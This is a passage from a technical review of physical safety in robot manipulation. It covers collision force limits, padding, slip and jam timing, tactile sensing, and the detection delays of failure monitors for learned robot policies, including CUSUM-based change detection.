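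A robot that complies with the limits can still injure someone. Thumm and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which sharp or edged objects damaged clamped skin at levels that the standard permits. In a follow-up study, when the body part could move away, critical skin injuries occurred only at 5 to 20 times the impact speed.

### Limiting the first peak in advance

Thumm and colleagues also conclude from earlier experiments that stopping on contact comes too late to reduce the first peak much and mainly helps against clamping. Engineers therefore have to limit the peak before any contact happens, through the arm's speed, its moving mass or its padding. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the peak by assuming that all the energy of the collision goes into compressing the body part like a spring:

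F = v × √(k × μ), where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

When an arm with effective mass m_R hits a body part of mass m_H and stiffness k at speed v, the peak force is v√(μk), where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) is the reduced mass. The formula has no term for reaction time. Halving the speed halves the peak force. For a trapped hand, m_H counts as infinite, so μ equals m_R, and halving the peak force with a lighter arm requires cutting its effective mass to a quarter.

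Svarny and colleagues apply this to a UR10e with an effective mass of 15 kg and a hand stiffness of 75,000 N/m. If the hand is trapped, the arm can move at up to 0.26 m/s before the peak force exceeds 280 N, or 0.13 m/s if the limit is 140 N. If the arm instead hits a free body part with a mass of 5.3 kg, the formula allows about 0.52 m/s under the 280 N limit.

The final draft of ISO 10218-2 also includes a reduced-speed mode, which treats contact with a blunt robot as safe below 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots exceed the force limits even at this speed. The formula supports their objection, since it predicts that an arm with an effective mass of 50 kg moving at 0.25 m/s would hit a trapped hand with a peak force of about 480 N.

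Slow robots get less done, so Thumm and colleagues designed a controller that slows the arm only when contact is possible. In each control cycle, it calculates all the positions that the person and the arm could reach before the arm can stop. If these overlap, it lowers the arm's speed until the energy of a possible collision is within the limit for the body part that could be hit. The limit is higher if the arm cannot trap the person. The controller needs a measurement of the person's position with bounded error and delay, but it does not need to detect that the policy is failing.

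Rustler and colleagues use the force formula to avoid needless stops. When their robot touches something, it estimates the peak force from the speed and effective mass of the part that made contact, and stops only if the estimate exceeds the limit. In a mock pick-and-place task, this raised productivity by more than 45 percent compared with stopping at every touch. Their program decides about once every 40 ms, so a stop will usually come too late to lower the peak force.

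### Padding and the type of stop

Svarny and colleagues ran 2,250 collisions to examine how much of a soft skin's benefit comes from its padding and how much from its sensors. They fitted a UR10e, a KUKA LBR iiwa and a large industrial KUKA arm with air-filled pads. A push of about 2 N at the point of impact raised the pressure in a pad enough to trigger a stop. A force gauge on sliding rails simulated a hand that was free to move, and a fixed gauge simulated a trapped hand.

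The tests on the two lighter arms compared three conditions: a bare robot, a robot with padding that could not trigger a stop, and a robot with padding that could. The table shows the average change in peak force relative to the bare robot. Any collision detection built into the three robots' controllers stayed on.

| Robot and padding | Free gauge | Fixed gauge |
|---|---|---|
| UR10e, padding only | −40% | −6% |
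| UR10e, padding with category 2 stop | −39% | −10% |
| UR10e, padding with category 1 stop | — | −56% |
| LBR iiwa, padding only | −46% | −32% |
| LBR iiwa, padding with category 0 stop | −45% | −40% |

In the tests against the free gauge, all of the benefit came from the padding. The sensors added none, although on the UR10e they started the stop as soon as something touched the pad.

When the UR10e hit the fixed gauge, both types of stop began about equally soon after contact, but the category 1 emergency stop cut the peak by 56 percent and the category 2 stop by only 10 percent. The difference came from how the arm braked. The emergency stop's drawback was that it left the arm pressing on the gauge, although with less than 140 N, while after a category 2 stop the arm generally bounced back.

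On the LBR iiwa, the result also depended on how the robot's own torque sensors were set up. When they triggered only a category 1 stop, padding alone lowered the peak by 26 percent, and padding with a category 0 stop lowered it by 67 percent. But the pads' manufacturer advises against category 0 stops because frequent ones could damage the robot. Even with padding, the LBR iiwa's clamping force sometimes exceeded 140 N.

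The padding lowers the peak by absorbing energy. A pad with a stiffness of 3,000 N/m that compresses by 16 mm stores ½ × 3,000 × 0.016², or about 0.38 J. When Svarny and colleagues add this energy to the standard's formula, the permissible speed of the UR10e against a trapped hand rises from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s for brief contact and from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s for lasting contact. But padding without sensors cushions the contact, so the robot's own sensors detect it later, and until then the arm keeps moving and may trap the person.

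The formula is only a rough guide. In some settings, the robots stayed within the force limits at up to four times the speed the formula allows. Svarny and colleagues recommend measuring the forces on the actual installation.

The industrial KUKA arm weighs about 255 kg and has no collision detection of its own. Against the free gauge, the force stayed below 280 N at speeds up to 0.6 m/s, even without padding. Against the fixed gauge, the researchers tested the arm only with pads that triggered a stop, because any other setup would have endangered the equipment. In one direction, the force still exceeded the gauge's 500 N limit at speeds above 0.3 m/s.

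## Slips, drops and jams: how fast handling failures develop

When a robot traps someone's hand, it has half a second before the lower force limit applies. A robot that drops a glass often has less time than that. From a height h, the glass reaches the ground in

t = √(2h/g)

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s².

| Height | Time to impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.14 s | 1.4 m/s |
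| 50 cm | 0.32 s | 3.1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.45 s | 4.4 m/s |

A dropped glass falls 78 cm in 400 ms, so a policy with a 400 ms step may not receive a single image of the fall. Few robots could catch the glass anyway, so a useful alarm has to come while the fingers still hold it. A glass carried lower lands sooner but also more softly, so for drops, a short time to harm does not by itself mean a high risk.

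### How long an object takes to slide out

Suppose an object can slide 20 mm before it leaves the fingers. With no friction, it would slide out in 64 ms. If friction carried half the object's weight, the slide would take 90 ms, and if it carried nine tenths, about 200 ms.

The grip has to tighten well before then, because the object needs some distance to stop. If friction supports half the object's weight at first, and the tighter grip raises it to one and a half times the weight, the object slows at the same rate at which it sped up. After sliding 10 mm, it therefore needs another 10 mm to stop. The first 10 mm takes 64 ms, so the tighter grip must take effect within that time.

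According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, people raise their grip force about 74 ms after a tiny slip, before they can respond voluntarily. Numbing the fingertips delays and weakens this reflex, so it depends mainly on sensors in the skin.

### Slip begins at the edge

An object held by soft fingertips rarely starts to slide all at once. Each small patch of the contact area holds until the sideways force on it exceeds the pressing force times the coefficient of friction. A rounded fingertip presses hardest in the middle, so the patches at the edge slip first. As the load grows, the slip spreads until the whole contact surface is sliding, as *Robust Learning-Based Incipient Slip Detection using the PapillArray Optical Tactile Sensor* (2023) describes. Engineers call the early stage incipient slip and the later one gross slip.

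Tactile sensors detect slip in two main ways. Some track how the sensor's soft skin deforms or how the pressure on it shifts. Others pick up the vibrations of surfaces rubbing against each other.

*A Neuromorphic Incipient Slip Detection System using Papillae Morphology* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a sensor that makes the early stage of slip easier to detect. The sensor is covered with rings of soft pillars that are taller towards the centre, so the outer pillars slip first. A camera inside records changes in brightness as the pillars bend. When a robot slid the sensor along an acrylic plate, a neural network recognised incipient slip an average of 88 ms after it began. In further trials, the robot slowly withdrew the sensor until the plate slid down under its own weight. The network recognised incipient slip at least 360 ms before gross slip in every one of these trials.

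That would be ample time to tighten a grip, but the robot withdrew the sensor at no more than 0.7 mm/s, and no gripper acted on the alarm. A sudden tug could make the early stage much shorter. *Slip detection for grasp stabilisation with a multi-fingered tactile robot hand* (2020) warns that incipient slip may be brief, and an initial inspection of its data found no incipient slip. The robot hand responded to gross slip instead and still kept unfamiliar objects from falling.

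### From slip to a tighter grip

Three recent papers measured how quickly a gripper can detect slip and respond to it: *SlipSense* (Jian, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (Ayral, Aloui and Grossard, 2026) and *FORTE* (Shang, Seo and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Sensors and sampling rate | Slip to detection | Grip response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
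| Jian and colleagues | Pressure array, 240 Hz; accelerometer, 8 kHz | 76% of slips within 21 ms | Peak force about 50 ms after detection | 95 of 100 objects kept |
| Ayral and colleagues | Piezoelectric film, 10 kHz; pressure arrays | 20 ms on the bench, 100–400 ms live | Slip ended 185 ms after the grip began to tighten (bench) | Objects slid 3–20 mm in three live examples |
| Shang and colleagues | Air channels in soft fingers, 2 kHz | Under 100 ms | New motor command every 40 ms | 285 of 310 lifts succeeded |

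Jian and colleagues used a motorised stand to pull objects through a gripper at 2 to 18 mm/s. The stand measured the object's position to 0.02 mm, so they knew when slip began without relying on the tactile sensor. Slow slips took longest to detect, but the object moved less before detection. At 2 mm/s, the longest delay was about 440 ms, in which the object moved less than 1 mm. At 18 mm/s, the longest was 83 ms, in which it moved 1.5 mm. An object in free fall passes 18 mm/s within 2 ms, so these tests cover only slow slips.

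The pressure array and the accelerometer worked much better together. With the pressure array alone, the median delay on unfamiliar objects was about 150 ms. The accelerometer alone took about 12 ms, but it falsely detected slip twice as often as the combination because other vibrations also triggered it.

For the live trials, Jian and colleagues mounted the sensors on a robot hand, and four people pulled at ten unfamiliar objects. The hand detected all 100 slips without a false alarm. It lost five objects because its fingers pushed a cable out of the grasp as they closed. Detection and computing took 23 ms on the stand and the grip takes 50 ms, for a total of 73 ms, close to the human reflex. That would exceed the 64 ms limit in the sliding example by 9 ms, although the grip starts to slow the object before reaching peak force. They have not yet measured how well the system detects slip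 while the arm is moving.

Ayral and colleagues had a much larger gap between bench and live delays. They detected slip in recorded signals after 20 ms on the bench, where the gripper tightened on a preset schedule. In the live system, the delay rose to 100–400 ms because the detector ran outside the robot's controller and received its data in blocks. They expect a response to begin after about 30 ms if the detector is built into the controller.

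The load also matters, because a delay that is harmless with a light object may be far too long with a heavy one. In the live examples, the gripper responded after 130 ms under a pull of 10 N, and the object slid 19 mm. Under 6 N, the gripper took 220 ms to respond, but the object slid only 3 mm.

Shang and colleagues tested whether slip detection lets a robot hold things gently. Their gripper lifted 31 kinds of object, starting with a grip of only 0.25 N and squeezing harder whenever it detected a slip. It succeeded in 91.9 percent of lifts, compared with 52.6 percent when it kept the initial grip. Closing the gripper all the way worked in 60 percent of lifts but broke or squashed most of the fragile objects.

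The failures had different causes. A hard-boiled egg and a smooth snack box slid so steadily that the sensor missed the slip in all 20 lifts. Better detection would help with both objects. A can of crisps fell even though the sensor had detected it slipping, because the gripper responded too slowly.

### Jammed parts

In a jam, the danger comes from force building up while the object stays where it is. If a plug catches on the rim of its socket and the arm keeps moving, the force grows as in the spring model of Bhatia and colleagues:

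F = k × v × t

At a contact stiffness of 20 N/mm and a speed of 0.1 m/s, the force reaches 100 N in 50 ms. If the arm brakes at 2 m/s², it moves another 2.5 mm and adds 50 N before it stops, so it must start braking within 25 ms of contact to stay below 100 N. At half the speed, it would have about 88 ms. Detection from joint torques can be fast enough, but a policy that receives new images every 400 ms is too slow.

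The grip may limit the force. If each of two fingers presses on the plug with 20 N and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, the plug starts to slide in the gripper when the force from the socket reaches 20 N, after only 10 ms. This protects the socket, but the plug's position in the gripper no longer matches the one the policy relies on.

A robot can also use this sliding as a signal to stop. In *A-SLIP* (2026), a robot pushed a held object against a wall and stopped when acoustic sensors in the gripper detected slip. The robot succeeded in every trial, compared with 62 percent of trials when it used a simpler classifier. The success rates do not measure how much force built up before the robot stopped.

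### Detecting contact with a camera

Most learned policies already use cameras, which might also be able to detect contact. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Based Collision Sensing Method for Stable Circular Object Grasping*, put a camera in the palm of a soft gripper. It took 20 images a second and tracked markers near the fingertips, which shift when a finger bends. To time the system, they drove the closed gripper at 0.5 m/s into a plate fitted with a fast force sensor.

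On average, the camera system detected the contact 205 ms after the force sensor did. A gripper that kept moving at 0.5 m/s would travel about 10 cm in that time. The full delay is slightly longer, because timing began only when the force had passed 60 percent of its peak. The paper points out that people take 241 ms to react to a touch, but the 74 ms grip reflex is a better comparison for a gripper that has to hold on to something.

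Camera-based touch sensing can be much faster. *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sensors that film a soft gel as it deforms. A commercial sensor sent its images to a PC, and the motor began to move 170 ms after contact. The researchers' own sensor took up to 400 images a second and processed them on a chip beside the camera, which cut the delay to 28 ms, including 18 ms for the motor. In the jam at 0.1 m/s, the force before the motor moved would reach about 340 N with the commercial sensor and 57 N with the faster one.

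The comparison changed both the camera and where the computing happened. In a separate test, a desktop processor took less than 1 ms to calculate the gel's shape in 99 percent of cases, so most of the improvement probably came from the faster camera and from bypassing the PC's data connection and operating system.

### Breakage and spills

Wang, Kamat and Bhansali (2026) point out in *SAFE* that a robot can often correct a slip before it loses the object, but can detect a fracture only after the object has cracked. The robot can still stop squeezing to keep the damage from spreading. This helps more with an eggshell, which gives way gradually, than with a potato chip, which breaks at once. In the *SAFE* recordings, fracture events had a median length of 495 ms.

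Wang and colleagues' gripper used two acoustic films and the motor's own signals to distinguish normal contact, slip and fracture. It made 104 classifications a second, but each drew on the last 500 ms of data, so the delay may be much longer than the 10 ms between classifications. The gripper handled objects successfully in 91.3 percent of 46 trials, compared with 71.7 and 60.9 percent for two fixed grip forces. Wang and colleagues also warn that tightening in large steps can break the object before the robot detects any slip, so the fastest grip reflex is not always the safest.

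As a rough estimate from wave theory, liquid in a cup 8 cm wide sloshes back and forth about 3.4 times a second, and the wave peaks within about 0.15 s if the arm brakes suddenly. An abrupt stop can therefore cause a spill itself.

### Failures that leave seconds

Other handling failures develop slowly. If the gripper closes beside a cup and the arm moves on without it, the arm takes two seconds to cross half a metre at 0.25 m/s, or five policy steps of 400 ms. No harm occurs until the robot acts as if the cup were there, for example by pouring water where the cup should be.

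A dropped glass leaves the gripper empty. An alarm two seconds after the drop would correctly indicate a failed task, but the glass would have been broken for most of that time. This delay matters for monitors that use the policy's internal activity, because researchers often score them on whether they detect a failed run, regardless of when.

Errors of judgement can also leave plenty of time for correction. In a simulation study by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, one robot picked up a knife instead of a peeler, and another turned on the wrong burner. Their supervising program normally checked the robot after eight seconds of movement. That is often soon enough to correct a wrong choice but far too late to prevent a drop. Slow failures can still cause harm, since the wrong burner could later start a fire.

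Extra time does not help if the robot uses it badly. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 failures from simulated runs and found that policies often repeated a failed action until they made the situation worse. Recovery became less likely as action chunks grew from 4 to 32 actions.

### What share of failures is fast

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many manipulation failures are fast. Researchers usually sort failures by cause, and failures with the same cause can develop at very different speeds. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) classes both closing the gripper on empty air and letting an object slip as grasp errors. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) found that failed grasps were the most common problem and that collisions were also frequent, usually with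 objects the robot was not trying to handle.

The available numbers vary widely with the robot and the task:

- In *UniBYD* (2025), which studied robot hands, collisions between hand and object accounted for 19 percent, drops for 9 percent, joint limits for 7 percent and collisions with the table for 3 percent. These appear to be shares of all 150 trials. If so, collisions and drops made up about four fifths of the failures.
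- Shen and colleagues examined 193 failed runs and estimated that 53 percent of failures were physical and 43 percent were errors of judgement. If errors of judgement count as slow, at most about half of the failures were fast.
- In *AeroManip-VLA* (2026), a flying robot lost its grip in 14.1 percent of transport runs that began with a learned grasp. This was most of the transport failures in one task and just under half in the other.
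- *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) lists slips and drops among the typical failures in 231 failed runs. Yet the robot stood idle for 39 percent of the control steps in those runs.

None of these figures measures how long the robot had before something was damaged. Recordings from Liu and colleagues could provide a first estimate. The researchers used a vision-language model to mark where the failure begins and ends in each video. They sorted the failures by how hard they were to recover from, but the marks could also show how quickly each one developed.

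## Why an alarm takes time: statistical theory and timing measurements

A slip can leave a robot a few hundredths of a second, while a missed grasp may leave several seconds. How much of that time passes before the alarm depends on three delays:

detection delay = waiting time + computing time + evidence time

The waiting time runs from the failure onset to the monitor's next observation, such as a camera image. The computing time is how long the robot's computer takes to turn that observation into a score. The evidence time is how long the monitor then needs to collect enough further observations to distinguish the failure from noise, and it is zero if the first score is clear enough. If a monitor detects early signs of a failure, the three delays together run from the first sign, so the alarm can come before the onset.

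### Waiting for the next observation

A slip or a collision can start at any moment between two policy calls. The example in the first section allows 150 ms for the alarm and uses the 400 ms policy step and 54 ms call of Podolinsky and colleagues. Even perfect recognition would catch only 24 percent of failures in time in this example, because 200 ms pass on average before an image can show the failure.

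The same calculation works for any monitor that can recognise a failure from a single observation. If an observation arrives every P milliseconds, computing takes C milliseconds and the alarm has to come within B milliseconds, the share of failures it catches in time is

(B − C) / P

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If C is larger than B, the monitor catches nothing in time, however often it gets new images. If C is small, almost everything depends on P. On their real robot, Podolinsky and colleagues executed 6 actions per call at 50 actions a second, so a policy step lasted only 120 ms. With the same 54 ms call, the share would rise from 24 to 80 percent, without any improvement to the monitor.

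The waiting time matters less when the policy's own plan is the problem. Podolinsky and colleagues' score is ready before the robot executes the action chunk from the same call. If the network's internal activity shows that the chunk will miss the cup, the alarm can stop the arm before the first wrong movement. This early warning is not available when an object slips halfway through a chunk.

### How long a policy call takes

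A call of 54 ms is fast for a VLA. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 ms on the same graphics card, an RTX 4090. On the newer RTX 5090, Seligmann and colleagues measured 77 ms for π0.5, a widely used VLA, and 136 ms for a smaller one called X-VLA. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) breaks the call down into its parts, again on an RTX 4090:

| Part of the call | Smallest network | Largest network |
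|---|---|---|
| Preparing the images | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| Interpreting images and instruction | 53 ms | 193 ms |
| Generating the actions | 35 ms | 35 ms |
| Total | 103 ms | 243 ms |

A monitor that waits for the largest network to complete a call can never meet a 150 ms deadline. A larger policy may fail less often, but it also delays any alarm that depends on it.

A monitor can sometimes compute its score before the call finishes. Podolinsky and colleagues' probe reads the part of the network that interprets the images, so in principle it could run while the policy is still generating actions. In the DASH system this would save only 35 ms. In X-VLA, interpreting the images takes 17 ms and most of the remaining time goes into generating actions, so the saving could exceed 100 ms.

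Published call times can also leave out delays on a real robot. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) reports how fast its network runs on the server, but sending data between server and robot typically adds 10 to 15 ms. In the 150 ms example, an extra 15 ms would lower the share of failures caught from 24 to 20 percent. The Xiaomi system aligns all its sensors to a common clock that ticks 30 times a second, so up to 33 ms can pass before a new event enters the input.

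Averages also don't show how long the slow cases take. Podolinsky and colleagues report the median scoring time over up to 2,000 steps, measured after the program had warmed up, which means half of those steps took at least that long.

### What it costs to compute a score

Podolinsky and colleagues timed several monitors on one computer with the same policy. Their own monitor is a probe, a small neural network that reads the policy's internal activity. It has 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2 percent as many as the VLA.

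A simpler method compares the current internal activity with stored examples from successful and failed runs. The score rises if the nearest failed examples are closer than the nearest successful ones. This nearest-neighbour method needs almost no training, but it must keep every training step in memory, about 3 GB in this test. It also searches all of them for each new score, so more training data would make it slower.

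A third method, STAC, checks whether a policy's consecutive plans agree. At each call, the policy plans further ahead than the robot executes, so consecutive plans overlap in time. A policy that is working well should make similar plans for the overlap. Many policies choose at random among several valid movements, so comparing two single plans could be misleading. STAC therefore samples a batch of plans at every call and compares consecutive batches.

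Each total in the table is the measured scoring time plus the 54 ms call and the average wait of 200 ms, assuming that one score is enough for an alarm. GPU means the graphics card and CPU the computer's main processor.

| Monitor | Scoring time | Average delay | Alarms within 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podolinsky and colleagues' probe, GPU | 0.12 ms | 254 ms | 24% |
| Podolinsky and colleagues' probe, CPU | 0.94 ms | 255 ms | 24% |
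| Nearest neighbour, GPU | 13 ms | 267 ms | 21% |
| Nearest neighbour, CPU | 369 ms | 623 ms | 0% |
| STAC, GPU | 21 ms, including sampling 10 plans | 275 ms | 19% |

On the CPU, the nearest-neighbour method takes almost a whole policy step in simulation. On the real robot, with its 120 ms steps, it would fall further behind with every call. The probe is already so fast that speeding it up would bring no visible benefit. Podolinsky and colleagues note that the policy's frequency limits how fast a monitor needs to be. That is true of a monitor that gets its data from the policy, but it also means that most of the delay comes from outside the monitor.

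VLA-FAIL, a monitor by Seligmann and colleagues, adds similarly little delay and doesn't require training a probe. It combines two scores. One measures how far the network's internal features lie from those in the training data. The other compares overlapping plans, as STAC does, but uses only the plan that the robot has to generate anyway. Together they lengthened the call from 136 to 139 ms for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 ms for π0.5. Preparing the feature score took about an hour of computing and requires access to the training data.

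Seligmann and colleagues compared it with three methods, including STAC, that each used 32 samples per call. None of the three could keep up with the robot, so the team ran them on recordings. The results therefore show what the methods could detect, but not when a live alarm would have arrived.

This result is not directly comparable with the 21 ms that Podolinsky and colleagues measured for STAC, because they used 10 plans instead of 32 and a different policy and graphics card. A slow monitor can also affect the policy itself. Seligmann and colleagues warn that extra delay between image and action can push the robot into situations it was not trained for.

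### How much evidence an alarm needs

Scores go up and down even in successful runs, so a single high score may not indicate a failure. Quickest change detection is the theory of how soon one can detect a change in a noisy stream of data without raising too many false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the problem to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s.

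Walter Shewhart's early rule raises an alarm as soon as one observation falls outside fixed limits. A robot monitor that compares only its latest score with a threshold works the same way. The rule is simple, but it can be very slow to detect small changes because it ignores earlier observations.

E. S. Page's cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. For each observation x, it computes

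ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

where f₀ describes how likely each value is in normal operation and f₁ how likely it is after the failure has begun. The result is positive if x fits the failure better and negative if it fits normal operation better. The test then updates a running total W:

W_new = max( 0, W_old + ℓ(x) )

The detector raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. W never falls below zero, so a long successful stretch cannot build up a negative total that a later failure would first have to cancel.

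Suppose a score normally varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a failure shifts its average to 1. Then ℓ(x) = x − 0.5. If W starts at 0 and the next four scores are 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1, W becomes 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.9. W climbs even though none of these scores is remarkable alone.

To set the threshold, an engineer first decides how many observations should pass on average between false alarms. If this number is γ, the threshold b = ln(γ) is high enough. Once the failure has begun, W rises by an average of D per observation. D is the information that each observation carries about the failure, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The number of observations until the alarm is therefore roughly

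N ≈ ln(γ) / D

For a bell-shaped score that shifts by μ standard deviations, D is μ²/2, so the example has D = 0.5.

No rule can do much better under these assumptions. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the shortest possible worst-case average delay approaches ln(γ)/D as false alarms become rarer, a result that *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) restates in this form. The formula is only an approximation when γ is finite. George Moustakides later showed that CUSUM with the right threshold is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

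The next table applies it to different sources of data, with D = 0.5 and one false alarm an hour.

| Source of observations | Observations per second | γ | Observations needed | Evidence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy call every 400 ms | 2.5 | 9,000 | 18 | 7.3 s |
| Policy call every 120 ms | 8.3 | 30,000 | 21 | 2.5 s |
| Camera | 30 | 108,000 | 23 | 0.8 s |
| Joint sensors | 1,000 | 3,600,000 | 30 | 0.03 s |

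The joint sensors need more observations than the slow policy because they have more chances per hour of a false alarm. But their observations arrive 400 times as often, so the delay is about 240 times shorter. For a failure that shifts the score this little, the slow policy's evidence time is far longer than its waiting and computing times combined.

Accepting more false alarms helps relatively little, because the delay depends on γ only through its logarithm. At 2.5 observations a second, allowing one false alarm a minute instead of one an hour cuts the delay from 7.3 to 4.0 s. A clearer signal helps much more. If the failure shifts the score by two standard deviations instead of one, D rises to 2 and the delay falls to 1.8 s, even with only one false alarm an hour.

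By the same formula, one observation is enough at this false-alarm rate only if D is about 9.1, which is a shift of about 4.3 standard deviations. The 24 percent calculated earlier applies only to failures this obvious, and for them CUSUM has little advantage over a simple threshold. Its advantage is large for a shift of one standard deviation, which a threshold on the latest score, with the same false-alarm rate, would need about 280 observations on average to detect, or nearly two minutes.

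Robotics papers usually report false alarms per run. If a run lasts a minute and 5 percent of successful runs trigger an alarm, false alarms come about once every 20 minutes of successful operation. At that rate, the evidence time in the example would be 6.4 s.

### Where the theory does not fit a robot

The formula gives an average delay, but a robot must react before a deadline. A monitor that detects half of all drops immediately and the other half after ten seconds has the same average delay as one that always takes five seconds, but only the first would ever detect a drop in time to save a glass. Halme and Koivunen describe variants that fit this problem better. In one, the penalty for delay grows exponentially, and the optimal test adds a small constant to W at every step so that the alarm comes sooner. A similar test suits changes that are visible only for a limited time, such as a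 slip, which is visible only until the object leaves the fingers.

The test also requires f₁, the distribution of scores after a failure. Nobody knows this distribution in advance for every way a learned policy can fail. An engineer can estimate it from recorded failures, but a new kind of failure may produce different scores and take longer to detect than the formula predicts.

The most serious problem is probably the assumption that observations are independent. Two camera images taken 33 ms apart share most of their content, and the same disturbance can affect many readings in a row. A shadow that raises one score will probably raise the next, and a test that treats those scores as separate evidence counts the same error repeatedly.

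Tests designed for independent data can raise too many false alarms when the noise is correlated. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) set a threshold to give 5 percent false detections on independent data, then applied it to correlated noise. The false detection rate rose substantially as the correlation grew. Raising the threshold brought the rate back under control, but a higher threshold also makes real changes harder to detect. In the experiments of *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), an unadjusted detector could end up raising an alarm every time. One remedy was to estimate how much the noise varies over long periods and scale the test accordingly. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) reports that many earlier studies also found standard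 tests seriously misleading on correlated data.

The 30 ms result for joint sensors is therefore the least reliable in the table. The collision detector of Mohammad and colleagues smooths its force estimate with a time constant of 50 ms. If the remaining noise stays correlated over the same period, a thousand readings a second provide about as much information about a lasting shift as ten independent ones. The evidence time for a shift of one standard deviation would be about 2 s. Robots still detect real collisions within milliseconds, as the crash tests showed, because a hard contact moves the estimate by many standard deviations.

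Setting the threshold on complete runs avoids part of the problem. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) add up the scores from STAC, which they developed, over each run and set the threshold so that about 95 percent of successful runs stay below it. Correlation within a run then no longer affects the false-alarm rate, because each run counts as one example. This requires new runs to resemble those used for calibration.

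This protects against false alarms but does not limit the delay, and the sum can make the delay longer when a failure starts early. Unlike CUSUM's total, STAC's never goes down. Suppose a successful run adds about 1 at each of 50 calls, the threshold is 55, and a failure triples the amount added per call. If the failure begins after 40 calls, the total reaches the threshold 5 calls later. If the same failure begins after 10 calls, this takes 15 calls.

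### What smoothing does to the delay

Many monitors smooth their scores so that a single outlier does not stop the robot. Seligmann and colleagues do this with the score that compares overlapping plans. A policy may change its plan for good reasons, and in their view only repeated changes suggest a failure. At each update, the monitor computes

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest measurement

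If the measurement jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score after n updates is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The score is 0.47 after six updates and 0.52 after seven, so it takes seven updates to reflect half of the change. With a 400 ms policy step, the seventh update comes 2.4 s after the first. Reflecting 90 percent of the change takes 22 updates, or more than 8 s.

How much this delays the alarm depends on the threshold. The alarm comes at the seventh update if the threshold is half the size of the jump, and at the first if it is a tenth of the jump or less. The momentum observer in the collision tests also responded this way to strong and weak forces, but its time constant was 50 ms, whereas here it would be about 3.8 s.

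Smoothing reduces the score's random variation to less than a quarter of its original size, provided that the errors of successive measurements are independent. The engineer can then lower the threshold without causing more false alarms. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, stronger smoothing made detection more accurate but tended to delay it, and an intermediate setting worked best overall.

The monitor's other score, the distance from the training features, is not smoothed. Either score can raise an alarm by crossing its threshold, so a sudden, obvious change can be detected before the smoothed score crosses. In one recorded failure, the smoothed score crossed late and the unsmoothed score gave the earlier alarm. The unsmoothed score only helps with failures that change the features, so a policy that repeatedly changes its plan in a familiar-looking scene may still go undetected for several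 steps.

### Vision-language models as judges

Some failures are hard to recognise from a policy's internal activity or overlapping plans, as when it may smoothly put the right object in the wrong box. A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images in words, can compare a video of the run with the task description. Agia and colleagues gave such a model the images so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asked it to reason about the robot's progress before deciding whether the run was failing.

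GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took 14.0 s on average to answer. Newer systems are faster. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that monitors based on large vision-language models run about one check a second, and warns that a diagnosis can arrive after the collision it should prevent. A detector called RC-NF signals in under 100 ms. It compares the motion of the robot and the relevant objects with successful demonstrations.

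A robot can send the model a new question before the previous answer arrives. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that can query a vision-language model at every policy step without making the robot wait for the answer. This shortens the waiting time but not the computing time. If each step takes 400 ms and each answer takes 14 s, about 35 questions would be unanswered at once, and every answer would describe the scene as it was 14 s earlier. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s could travel 3.5 m in that time.

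### Running fast and slow checks together

Agia and colleagues therefore combined two monitors in a system called Sentinel. STAC runs at every policy call and checks for erratic behaviour, which can knock things over within moments. The vision-language model runs in parallel and checks whether the robot has stalled or is smoothly doing the wrong thing. Such failures usually leave more time, so a slow answer can still be useful. The robot stops if either monitor raises an alarm.

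In ten failed runs of a chair-pushing task on a real robot, STAC's alarms came after 9.8 s on average and the vision-language model's after 12.9 s. The combined system averaged 9.6 s and also caught failures that one of the two missed. These times are measured from the start of the run, so they include the period before anything went wrong.

*ROBOBRIDGE* (Yoon, Yoo et al., 2026) runs a slow check only after a fast one has stopped the robot. Most control steps succeed, so fully diagnosing each one would mostly waste computing time. During the run, a model such as a vision-language model gives only a yes-or-no answer and a confidence value, without writing out its reasoning. If it reports a failure with high confidence, the robot halts, and a second model looks for the cause and decides whether to repeat the movement, calculate a new path, make a new plan or examine the whole scene again.

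In this design, the diagnosis can take several seconds without adding to the detection delay, because the arm has already stopped. However, the second model is never run on a failure that the first one misses. Sentinel's parallel check can catch such a failure, but it has to run the compute-heavy model throughout. Stopping first also makes sense only if stopping is safe. A robot that halts while pouring water may need a fallback before the diagnosis has finished.

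More monitors mean more chances of a false alarm. If three monitors each give one false alarm an hour, the robot may stop three times an hour for no reason. To keep the total at one an hour, each monitor's γ has to triple. By the CUSUM formula with D = 0.5, this adds about two observations to each monitor's delay, which is 0.9 s at 2.5 observations a second and 2 ms at 1,000. Adding a fast check to a slow one therefore adds little delay.

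### What faster replanning would change

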